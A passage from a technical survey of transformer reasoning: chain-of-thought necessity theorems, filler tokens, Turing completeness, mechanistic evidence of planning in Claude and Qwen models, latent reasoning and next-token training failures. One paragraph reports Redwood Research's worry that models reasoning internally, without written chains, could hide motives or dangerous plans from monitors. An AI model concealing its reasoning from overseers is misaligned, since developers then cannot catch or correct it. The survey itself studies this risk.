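The proof doesn't depend on any conjecture about complexity classes, but it assumes that real transformers pass on as little information as the simplified model does. The two theories also differ on which tasks are hard. Deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s takes a single majority gate, so it is easy in TC⁰, but it is hard in the simplified model. Deciding whether the number of 1s is odd is easy in the simplified model, because the running result fits in one bit, but it lies outside AC⁰. The lower bound is therefore most convincing as a prediction about real models, and the token counts support that prediction.

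### The ceiling of a task

Most of these results concern what some suitably built transformer can do. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, asked instead what an already trained transformer can still do when it loses the content of its chain. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it:

$$\text{ceiling}_n(d,s)=\sup_{C}\,\Pr_{x}\,[\,C(x)=y(x)\,]$$

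Here *x* is a random input of length *n*, *y*(*x*) is the right answer, and *C* ranges over TC⁰-type circuits with depth at most *d* and at most *nˢ* gates, which may use randomness. The limits on depth and size are necessary because a large enough circuit could store all the answers for one input length.

Five cups have 120 possible orders, so a random guess at the final order is right once in 120 attempts. A shallow circuit can raise that accuracy to 1/60 by counting swaps, because an even number of swaps can lead to only 60 of the orders and an odd number only to the other 60. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, such a circuit can do practically no better on long lists. If the task allows only moves that amount to an even number of swaps, just 60 orders are possible and counting no longer helps. The highest achievable accuracy is again about 1/60, which is now the same as guessing. He and colleagues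 call such a task maximally serial.

The theory depends on a simple observation. Running a fixed transformer two, five or any other constant number of times still amounts to a shallow circuit, because the depths add up to a constant. He and colleagues derive three theorems from this:

- **Necessity.** Suppose someone replaces the finished chain with text that doesn't depend on its content, such as dots or a copy of the question. The model's accuracy then cannot exceed the ceiling. The work that went into the original chain is lost, and what remains is a single shallow computation.
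- **Depth.** If a model's accuracy is above the ceiling, no shallow computation can produce chains like the model's own. Let *η* be the average total variation distance between the imitation chains and the real ones, meaning the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of chains. Then

$$\text{accuracy}-\text{ceiling}\le\eta$$

- **Locality.** The model produces its answer in one pass after the chain ends. A shallow circuit can therefore read the answer from the question and the finished chain at least as accurately as the model does, so all the work that has to happen in sequence happens in the chain.

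If a model is always right on a task with a ceiling of 1/60, the Depth theorem implies that *η* is at least 59/60. Imitation chains produced by a shallow computation would therefore have almost nothing in common with the real ones.

The theorems hold however the model is trained, and they don't rely on the conjecture about TC⁰ and NC¹. He and colleagues use a slightly stronger form of that conjecture only to calculate the ceiling for the cups. The theorems don't establish how fast the chain must grow, but He and colleagues conjecture that its length must be nearly proportional to the length of the list of moves. Proofs of similar bounds exist for other tasks, including the three that Tomlinson and colleagues studied, but these proofs rely on simplified models of a transformer.

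The theorems are about reliance, meaning that the answer causally depends on the chain. They don't require the chain to be readable or to include the real reasons for the answer.

#### Small transformers

He and colleagues trained transformers with two, four or eight layers from scratch on lists of 8 to 128 permutations. Those that learned to write every intermediate product solved the even-permutation task perfectly at every length. When the researchers replaced the chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, around the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer also depended on the chain. Their accuracy was 71% to 80% with it and at most 1.9% after the researchers erased it.

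Networks trained to answer without a chain of thought had the correct running product as the target at every position, the most detailed training signal possible. A network with two layers could follow about the first eight permutations of a list, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110. Beyond its limit, each network's answers became unreliable, as one would expect if a single pass can perform only a limited number of steps.

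The researchers repeated this with other kinds of list. For lists of 128 elements, four-layer networks without a chain reached these accuracies:

| Elements in the list | Guessing | Ceiling | Reached without a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers added modulo 60 | 1/60 | 1 | 1 |
| A more complex group with a known shallow solution | 1/60 | 1 | 1/4 |
| All permutations of five objects | 1/120 | about 1/60 | about 1/60 |
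| Even permutations of five objects | 1/60 | about 1/60 | about 1/60 |

The complex group shows that a network may not learn everything it can express. A shallow circuit can solve the task completely, but the networks learned only the part that counting can solve and guessed the rest.

Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. Networks that wrote only every second, fourth or eighth product did no better than guessing. This failure doesn't follow from the theorems, because a chain half as long still grows with the list, and a four-layer network has more than enough depth to combine two permutations in one pass. Training seems to have failed to find a solution that exists.

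#### Open reasoning models

He and colleagues then put the even-permutation task into words, as a series of rotations of an object, and gave it to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights. The largest solved 62% of the problems with four rotations and 29% of those with eight. When filler replaced the chain of thought, no model solved more than 3% of the problems.

Filler also reduced accuracy to the guessing level on tasks with a shallow solution, such as adding numbers modulo 60, where the researchers had expected it to do little harm. The models had worked through these problems step by step instead of using the shallow solution. A collapse after erasing a chain therefore shows that the model tested needed its chain, but not that every model would.

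This matters for their tests on mathematics problems, where nobody knows the ceiling. He and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B and three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500. They also tested Qwen3-32B on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. After each model finished its chain of thought, they changed the text and forced the model to answer immediately.

Replacing the chain with filler lowered the four models' accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on AIME 2024 and 69 on AIME 2025. The models still solved between 13% and 33% of the MATH-500 problems with filler, and the largest model solved the most. The same pattern appeared in 19 models that had gone through further reward training, some of them with random rewards. The researchers excluded three other such models from the comparison because their forced answers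 did not depend on the chain.

Shuffling the sentences of the chain after the model had written it in order changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. By then some sentence usually states the answer and the model only has to find it, so the result doesn't show that order is unimportant while the chain is being written. Tests with shortened chains support this explanation. When Qwen3-32B kept the first quarter, half or three quarters of its chain on AIME 2024, it answered 13%, 33% and 60% of the problems correctly. The right answer already appeared in 16%, 38% and 68% of those shortened chains.

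Shuffling individual tokens did as much harm as erasing the chain, even though 33% to 45% of the shuffled texts still contained the right answer. He and colleagues suggest that putting the tokens back in order takes more sequential work than one pass can do. This explanation calls for caution, because they also prove that two models can write identical chains and react to shuffling in opposite ways. The models may fail on shuffled text because they have never encountered any. Erasing the chain is much better evidence because it removes the information altogether.

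### Filler tokens

If a chain of thought helps by allowing more computation, meaningless tokens might help too. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* with a task called 3SUM. The model gets a list of short digit strings, such as 05, 75, 22 and 13, and must decide whether three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. Here 75, 22 and 13 do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 are both 10.

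A transformer with four layers and 34 million weights failed on harder versions of a three-string matching task when it had to answer immediately. With a row of dots between the question and the answer, it reached 100% accuracy. The dots carry no information, but each one gives the network another position to compute in. One dot's position can hold the sum of the first and second strings, another the sum of the first and third, and so on. The next layer can then check all the pairs at the same time, looking for another string that matches each sum.

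Filler dots let a transformer do more computation in parallel, but they don't add sequential steps. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer with polynomially many filler tokens still solves only problems in TC⁰. Filler can help on 3SUM because the pairs can be checked independently, but it can't replace the rows of cups, since each row depends on the one before. The result is therefore compatible with the Necessity theorem, under which filler can raise accuracy only as far as the ceiling.

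The network had difficulty learning to use the filler dots. It succeeded when the training data also contained chains that listed the sums of the pairs, so that each dot had a natural counterpart in those chains. It did not learn to use filler from chains in which later steps depended on earlier results, as they do in human reasoning. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common tests with filler than without it.

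Newer models do gain from filler tokens. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that 50 counting tokens raised Kimi K2's accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6% on questions that require adding two remembered facts. On another two-step task, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61% to 70%. The paper also reports that filler placed before the question did not help, which makes sense because a position can only use the text before it. These gains are modest compared with those from a real chain of thought, but they show that current models can do some useful computation at filler positions without writing it out.

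### Ordinary benchmarks

In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (August 2026), Kurtulush looked for signs of these limits on standard tests. The work started from a 2024 theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu, who proved, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that a transformer with a given number of layers must fail to compose that many functions in sequence if the input is long enough. For Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the prompt would have to be about 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens long, so the theorem cannot explain any failure on a real test.

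Kurtulush gave three models between 164 and 800 questions from each of five tests, once with a strict limit on answer length and once with room for a chain of thought. On the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH, the chain of thought raised accuracy by 54 to 68 points. On MMLU and ARC, which mostly test knowledge, it added 0 to 4.6 points. On programming tasks, it raised the largest model's accuracy by 23 points but lowered the smallest model's by 29. Kurtulush does not explain this result.

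On GSM8K, a chain helped Qwen2.5-32B more on problems with more steps. Without a chain, the model answered 54% of the two- and three-step problems correctly, but only 18% of those with four to six steps. With a chain, it answered 95% and 92% correctly. Remembered answers don't seem to explain the chain's advantage, because it stayed at about 60 to 65 points when the problems had new names and numbers.

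Kurtulush describes GSM8K and MATH as P-complete, or among the hardest problems in P, but the label doesn't really fit. GSM8K problems have between two and eight steps, and a shallow circuit can in principle carry out any fixed number of arithmetic operations. These models failed on problems far shorter than those on which any theorem predicts failure. The failures more likely reflect limits on how many steps a network of this size has learned to fit into one pass, and on how much computation it gets. The experiment can't separate these two limits, since a chain always provides both intermediate results and extra computing time.

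### A model in a loop as a universal computer

Part of the Hacker News discussion of gpm's claim was about Turing completeness. In a typical version of the argument, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that language models have trouble keeping track of changing values, but "there is no fundamental reason" why they should not do this correctly, because transformers can simulate a Turing machine.

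Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) provide the most concrete support in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. They reduced a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, to 2,027 rules for rewriting a string of symbols. At each step, the model reads the symbols at the front of the string and adds its output to the end, and its context window then moves forward by one symbol. With a suitable prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly. By repeating these steps for long enough, the model can in principle carry out any computation.

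The result is correct, but it shows less about the model than it might seem to. Each rule depends on only two symbols, so a table with 2,027 lines could replace the model. The rest of the computation comes from the string, which holds both the program and its data. Software outside the network has to store that string. In ordinary use, the model would also have to write the program.

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object more generally that many proofs of Turing completeness let the context window or the numerical precision grow with the input. Such a proof describes a family of ever larger models, while a company deploys one model of fixed size. What that model can compute depends on what happens when its context is full:

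- If the system replaces old text with a summary that fits in the window, its memory is limited to a constant amount.
- If the window slides along a string and adds one symbol for each one it leaves behind, memory is proportional to the length of the input. Schuurmans and colleagues needed steps that add two symbols so that the string could grow.
- If the system can run programs in a language such as Python, it is Turing complete whatever the network does.

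*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) likewise shows that a single transformer with fixed precision cannot do arithmetic on numbers of every length, but an agent with a separate memory can simulate any Turing machine.

Finite context is a fairly weak objection to gpm. A laptop also has finite memory, and people still regard it as a general-purpose computer. For most problems, the practical question is whether the necessary steps fit in the context. If the chain's length grows with the square of the input length, a 1,000-token input needs about a million tokens, so context can be a constraint, but external storage can relieve it.

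A more serious problem for the argument is that the proofs of what transformers can do choose the weights by hand, and training may not find those weights. In experiments by He and colleagues, networks trained on permutations of five objects with only the final answer as the target did not even learn whether the total number of swaps was odd or even. Networks trained only on that question also stayed at chance, as did networks trained for 120,000 steps. A shallow circuit can compute the answer, and 21 of 30 training runs learned to do so when the running products were added as targets.

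## Planning and reasoning inside the model

A proof that some set of weights can do a task doesn't show what a trained model's weights do. To find out, researchers examine activations, the numbers that each layer computes at each token. They also alter some of these numbers during a forward pass and see how the output changes.

### Finding Texas on the way to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A single neuron in such a model usually responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a more readable replacement for part of the network. The replacement has 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas. For each prompt,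 the researchers drew a graph of how the active features influenced one another and the output. The graph describes the replacement, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude, which they tested by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

Haiku correctly completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a version of the prompt that named Oakland instead of Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento".

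So a single forward pass can carry out a two-step inference, with the intermediate result in the activations instead of the text. The graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model combined the inference with a shortcut.

Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 promotes answers that end in 5. Together they give 95. The same feature is active in texts with no visible sum. In a citation of volume 36 of a journal that began around 1960, it helped the model predict 1995 as the year of publication. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding numbers that both end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model reuses a procedure for addition, since a memorised citation would not change in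 this way.

These examples don't show how often Haiku reasons like this. The researchers found their graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases to present. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why one position draws on another.

### Choosing a rhyme before the line

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the second line with "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise the line and find a rhyme at the end. The "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like" in the middle of the line, which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features,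 the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

Anthropic's researchers added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the next line ended with that word 70% of the time. The recursion of Blondel and colleagues requires each token's score to reflect what can follow it, and Haiku does something similar here. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment exactly, because Haiku's weights are not public.

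Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for the same ability in open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count an internal representation as a plan only if it causes the model to produce a particular later word (forward planning) and also shapes the words in between so that they lead to that word (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", but "is" would come next whatever the capital was, so this would not count as backward planning.

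The simplest test used sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is "an", but only because "accountant" follows. The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Suppressing the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely. In cases that a model had got wrong, multiplying the activation of those features by five made "an" much more likely.

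Couplets gave weaker results. Hanna and Ameisen could redirect the rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models by changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line. But the words leading up to the new rhyme fit it no better than the original words did. The models mostly wrote the second line with little planning, then retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line when the second was nearly finished.

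Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more favourable conclusion after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They computed the average difference in activations between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another, then added that difference to the activations at the end of a new first line. In one case, this changed Gemma 2 9B's second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing", which rhymed with "wing", to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line did lead towards it. They call implicit planning universal in models with at least one billion weights.

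"Universal" seems too strong if planning means choosing an ending in advance. For most of these models, changing the activations worked well only at the last word of the first line, which the second line has to rhyme with. Changing them there is much like replacing "wing" with "height" in the prompt. A model that kept attending to that word as it wrote the second line would respond the same way, without having chosen an ending in advance.

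### Whether the model uses its plan

Much of the earlier evidence for planning came from probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a later word from a model's activations. But a model need not use everything that a probe can read. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could easily predict its future tokens, although the model plans nothing. In a poem, attention may copy the rhyme into the activations at the line break, where a probe could read it even if no later step did.

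Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared probes with interventions on the same kind of task. In the largest models of three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break. The researchers then replaced the activations at one position with those from a poem whose first line had a different ending, such as "fear" in place of "fright". This is called patching. These are the percentages of second lines that took the new rhyme when they patched all layers at once:

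| Model | Patching the last word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. Its rhyme depended on the last word up to about layer 30, and on the break after that. Five attention heads, the units that move information between positions, carried most of this information from the last word to the break. Patching only what those heads carried redirected 57% of the rhymes, compared with 63% for patching everything at the break at the best single layer. The test used only five pairs of poems, but the difference between Gemma and the other models is too large to be explained by the small sample. Model size doesn't explain it either, since the Llama model is more than twice as large.

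Smaller models seem to improvise. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani and Watts, 2025) found that Gemma-2-2B improvised on the poem task where Haiku planned, and switched between planning and improvising when it wrote code. In *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), patching the line break in the same model changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching.

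An intervention can also mislead, because a strong artificial signal may put the network in a state that it would never reach by itself. Jacopin added a feature for a rhyme word at the line break, and the model began the next line with that word in 703 of 720 cases. The line did not then end with the rhyme, so the intervention had a strong effect but did not act on a plan.

Suppressing a feature that is already active is a better test because it removes something the model may have been using. In Jacopin's experiments, the features chosen for suppression were inactive at the position where steering worked, so there was nothing to remove. Patching is also less artificial because it inserts activations that the model itself produced for a similar text. The evidence for planning in Haiku is fairly strong because suppressing the planned word and adding another both changed the whole line in the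 expected direction.

A newer Claude model gives similar results. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Claude Opus 4.6 to turn an activation into an English description, and another to turn the description back into an activation. At the line break after "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited it to mention a mouse instead, and replaced "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then converted both descriptions back into activations and added the difference between them to the original model's activation. This redirected the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house".

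Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can contain enough information to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. That seems right, so the change in the rhyme matters more than the wording of the description. They regard the Dallas experiment as the best available standard because the original model, not the replacement used to explain it, produced the answer "Sacramento".

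### Placing a line break

The line-break study that Astral Codex Ten cited examined the task of predicting line breaks in fixed-width text, where a line breaks if the next word would run past the edge. To predict the break, a model needs the line width, a running count of characters since the last break, and the length of the next word. With eight characters left, "rabbit" fits and "accountant" does not. But the model receives only tokens, which don't show how many characters they contain.

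In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku computes its position on the helix-shaped curve by adding up token lengths. Attention heads compare this position with the line width. Interventions on these representations supported the account. They also found character sequences that disrupt the count, much as an optical illusion misleads the eye.

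Astral Codex Ten gives a rough explanation of why the curve needs about six dimensions. Representing each possible count with its own feature would take 100 features for a line of 100 characters. A single feature that grew with the count would be too imprecise, so the model uses a number of dimensions in between.

The mechanism carries over only partly to other tasks. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in Gemma and Qwen models on four other tasks, including bracket depth and indentation. They found the curves where the model could compute the quantity from the token itself, but not where it had to combine information from several positions. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that size alone does not determine how well open models place line breaks.

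### How much a model can solve without writing

Case studies show which steps a model can take internally, but not how hard a problem it can solve that way. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) measures this on 43 benchmarks from different fields. The models, including GPT-5.5, must answer without a chain of thought. Each model's score is a time horizon, expressed like METR's in the time people take to do the tasks.

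A long time horizon can reflect a large memory as well as long internal reasoning, because the score is based on how long a task takes a person, not on how many sequential steps it requires. A model may immediately recall a fact that a person needs minutes to look up.

Three results suggest that models' internal reasoning is fairly short. Kimi K2 had difficulty adding two remembered facts, the sums that Sinha and colleagues' models could do directly were short, and Qwen3-32B's performance on AIME problems collapsed without its chain of thought. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, which may well do better.

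Redwood Research worries that if a model could reason extensively without writing its reasoning down, developers and monitoring systems could not easily read its motives or catch dangerous plans.

### Reasoning without choosing words

In a chain of thought, the model picks a token at every step, and only that token goes back to the first layer. Qwen3-32B represents each position with 5,120 numbers per layer, but a token from its vocabulary of about 152,000 carries at most about 17 bits. Later passes can use what each layer computed at earlier positions, but they can't send those results through the early layers again.

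Some designs instead feed the network's final hidden state (its last layer's activations at the current position) back in as the next input, without a token in between. Hao and colleagues introduced this method in 2024, and Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Thinking into the Future*. The model can repeat this many times before it writes a word. In a search for a route, a hidden state can blend several possible next places, so the next pass can follow them together, whereas a written step has to name one. Zhu and colleagues studied this blending in 2025 and found gains on tasks such as deciding whether one point in a network can be reached from another. A model can therefore take more steps in sequence without discrete tokens, as long as it has some way of returning its results to the first layer.

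Noci and colleagues' own method, latent lookahead, uses such states to predict several tokens ahead. Before certain tokens, the model feeds its hidden state back for a fixed number of steps. It is trained so that the first of these states predicts the next token, the second predicts the token after that, and so on. Information flows between the states in both directions, so the model can use a later state to correct an earlier one before it writes the next token.

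In a small Sudoku, for example, the first empty cell might allow 1 or 3. If a later cell in the same row can only be 3, the first must be 1. An ordinary model has to fill in the first cell before it reaches the later one. The researchers compared their method with ordinary next-token training and with "pause" tokens, a form of filler. These are the percentages solved:

| Task | Ordinary | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
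|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0 | 86.0 | 93.5 |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 |
| ProsQA (logical connections) | 80.5 | 82.5 | 91.8 |
| Maze | 18.5 | 19.5 | 21.5 |

Pause tokens did not improve the score on the full Sudoku, as one would expect if solving it requires more sequential steps. Latent lookahead nearly tripled the score but still failed on most of the puzzles. It also slows training, because ordinary pre-training handles all the tokens of a text in one pass, while each hidden step needs another pass that can't start until the previous one finishes.

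Diffusion language models also produce discrete tokens, but not in a fixed order. They learn by restoring randomly hidden parts of a text. To write, the model starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several passes, usually beginning with those it predicts most confidently. This suits Sudoku, where the easiest cell may be anywhere in the grid.

Ye, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Autoregression*, trained a diffusion model that solved 100% of their Sudoku puzzles, compared with 20.7% for an autoregressive model. On Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, the diffusion model scored 91.5% and the autoregressive model 45.8%.

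They also used a simpler task to find out why. The model had to follow a path through a small graph with one wrong branch, and the researchers varied how far ahead it had to look at the fork. With 50,000 training examples, a diffusion model with about 6 million weights was always right. An autoregressive model of the same size did little better than guessing when it had to look two or more places ahead, and models with up to 1.5 billion weights also failed at some distances. A fine-tuned LLaMA 7B succeeded at every distance. So autoregressive models can learn to look ahead on this task, but they need far more data or a much larger model.

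These results come from puzzles with a single short answer, and the autoregressive models had no chain of thought in which to try out a candidate and withdraw it. The results give little reason to think that choosing one token at a time is essential to reasoning or prevents it. Tokens have practical advantages. Developers can train on the enormous amount of text that people have written, and a person or another program can read a chain of thought made of words.

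## How next-token training and reward training teach reasoning

Premise 6 of gpm's argument is that training can find a model that computes the right next-token probabilities. Networks trained to track shuffled objects give some reason to doubt this, because they often failed to learn solutions they could represent. Whether training succeeds depends largely on what the training text contains between the question and the answer.

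### Training on given text

Suppose a training text contains the calculation "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408". When the network predicts 408 in pre-training, its input contains the correct 68, even if it would have written 78 itself. If the finished model writes 78 when answering a user, it has to continue from that error.

A model with the lowest possible loss would not be affected by this difference, but real models always have some error. In *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on programming solutions and compared its continuations with the real ones, using a frozen model's activations to measure similarity. The similarity fell as the continuations got longer.

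This is the familiar problem of compounding errors, which arises when the model generates text. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* raises the more basic problem that training may never produce an accurate predictor, even for text in which all the earlier tokens are correct.

### What a model can learn from worked steps

The strongest result in favour of premise 6 comes from *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023). Malach proved that even a very simple next-token predictor can learn a good approximation of any function that a computer can compute efficiently, if it is trained on a suitable dataset. The predictor multiplies each earlier token by a weight, adds up the results and writes 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise.

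Such a predictor can't directly work out whether exactly one of two bits, *a* and *b*, is 1. No choice of weights gives the right answer in all four cases. It succeeds if it can write one intermediate token, *c*:

1. Write *c* = 1 if *a* + *b* is at least 2.
2. Write the answer 1 if *a* + *b* − 2*c* is at least 1.

If both bits are 1, then *c* is 1 and the second total is 0, so the answer is 0. If only one bit is 1, then *c* is 0 and the answer is 1.

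Malach's proof does the same for every efficient computation. It breaks the computation into simple threshold steps and has the predictor write one token for each. Training is easy because the text contains every intermediate result, so the predictor learns many small steps instead of solving one large problem. An error rate of 0.001% per step is enough for a 1,000-step chain to be right 99% of the time, and the number of examples needed to reach that rate grows only polynomially.

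Malach tested the idea by training a network without attention on four-digit multiplications with every step written out. The network got 96.9% of the products exactly right on pairs of numbers outside the training data, compared with 5.3% for GPT-4 at the time.

The theorem establishes that a suitable dataset exists, and the proof constructs it from a predictor that already performs the computation. So the theorem shows that a model can learn a procedure through next-token training on text that spells it out, but not that the model can discover the procedure through training.

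The spelled-out text may also have to be long. Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens a task needs its length complexity, and shows that a shorter chain can make learning harder. In the parity task, the learner has to work out which bits in a string count and whether they contain an odd number of 1s. For 50 bits, a predictor that combines two bits per token needs up to 49 tokens. One that combines ten bits per token needs only about six, but to learn the first token it has to find the right set of ten bits among about 10 billion, rather than the right pair among 1,225.

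Malach's construction uses a different predictor for each step, whereas a language model uses the same weights for every token. Magen, Joshi and Vardi removed this difference in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (October 2026). They proved that a single artificial neuron, applied repeatedly to its own output, can carry out any circuit of *s* gates in a number of steps proportional to *s*².

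The neuron weights a token only by how many places back it is. If the gates' results stood next to each other, every neighbouring pair would share the weight for "one place back", although the circuit may need a different weight for each. Magen and colleagues therefore space out the results so that no two pairs are the same distance apart. For example, four results can go at steps 1, 2, 5 and 7, because the six distances between them are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The neuron writes zeros at the steps in between, which makes the chain long. A circuit of 1,000 gates takes on the order of a million steps.

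The neuron is also large, since it needs room for all the weights of the circuit it imitates, but it can learn. In one test, the researchers recorded every intermediate result of an image-recognition network on 4,000 pictures and trained a single neuron on these records. The neuron agreed with the original network on more than 99% of new pictures.

Magen and colleagues also show that if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn these predictors from questions and final answers without the intermediate results. This matters for premise 6 because people rarely write down every step.

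### The path-star graph

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, by Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan, describes a task where next-token training fails although the solution is simple. In a path-star graph, several arms lead away from a central starting point. The model receives all the links in random order, together with the start and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write the path between them. Here are two arms from an example by Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*:

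- 29 → 12 → 6 → 59 → 2
- 29 → 46 → 55 → 23 → 52

If the goal is 2, the right answer is "29 12 6 59 2". The only real choice is whether to go from 29 to 12 or 46, and the easy way to decide is to trace the arm backwards from 2, through 59 and 6, to 12.

During training, however, the network receives "29 12" before it predicts 6. It only needs to find the link that starts with 12. The same shortcut gives 59 and then 2, so the network can predict almost the whole path without looking for the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer.

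Once the network has learned the shortcut, only predicting 12 can still teach it the backward search, and this one token provides little guidance. The search takes three lookups in a row, and a network that gets any of them wrong will usually end up at the wrong point, just as if it had got them all wrong. If there were ten candidate operations for each lookup, only one combination in 1,000 would improve the prediction. With ten lookups, only one in 10 billion would. Under some simplifying assumptions, the paper proves that learning from this one token takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the arm.

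The experiments fit this account. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and a model with a different architecture on 200,000 graphs until the models reproduced the training answers perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models chose the right arm about half the time with two arms and about a fifth of the time with five, roughly as often as random guessing would. When the researchers supplied a first step onto a random arm, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

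Two changes to the training helped. When the models learned to write the path backwards from the goal, even small ones trained from scratch could solve the task. Replacing the given part of the answer with dummy tokens makes the shortcut impossible. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but usually the models couldn't even fit the training data.

The failure is compatible with Malach's theorem because the training text doesn't contain the chain of thought that the task requires, the backward path, before the answer. The failure comes from training rather than from writing one token at a time, since the same networks succeed when the tokens come in a different order.

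### When the task becomes learnable

Later work has found several ways around the problem. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained models to predict several tokens at each position, although the finished models still wrote one token at a time. On graphs with two arms, accuracy stayed at 50% with ordinary next-token training, however much data they used. Training the models to predict one more token at each position raised it to 100%. At the start, a network that has to predict both 12 and 6 can't rely on being given the 12 to find the 6, so it has to work from the goal.

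The shortcut is only part of the explanation. Huang and colleagues also tested trees that branch at every point, so that the previous token never determines the next one. Next-token training began to work there and improved with more data, but predicting several tokens still did better in most settings. The difference was largest on small logic puzzles of the kind used in the hardness proofs, where next-token training solved 10% and training to predict seven upcoming tokens solved 87%. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that predicting several tokens failed on graphs with five arms of length five, while its own method, learning the order in which tokens will appear, succeeded.

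Training models to predict several tokens is no longer limited to research experiments, since DeepSeek-V3 used a version of it. "Trained to predict the next token" is a slightly inaccurate description of how such models are pre-trained.

Frydenlund kept the ordinary next-token loss and changed the data instead. He generated new graphs throughout training, so that the models couldn't memorise them. The original task remained unlearnable even on graphs with nine points. But small graphs became learnable when he did any of the following:

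- replaced some of the given answer tokens with random ones
- allowed the goal to lie partway along an arm
- mixed arms of different lengths

According to Frydenlund, these changes work because they add easier versions of the same search. A goal two steps from the start requires a shorter search than one four steps away, and a model that has learned the short search can extend it. None of the methods worked well on larger graphs. He also questions whether the difficulty is planning. In one variant, the model had to write the first and last point of every arm, which requires no choice between arms, and it nearly always failed to pair them correctly.

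The amount of fresh data also affects the results. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) attributes the weaker scores of two earlier methods in its tests to using a fixed set of 200,000 graphs, whereas earlier papers generated new graphs for every batch.

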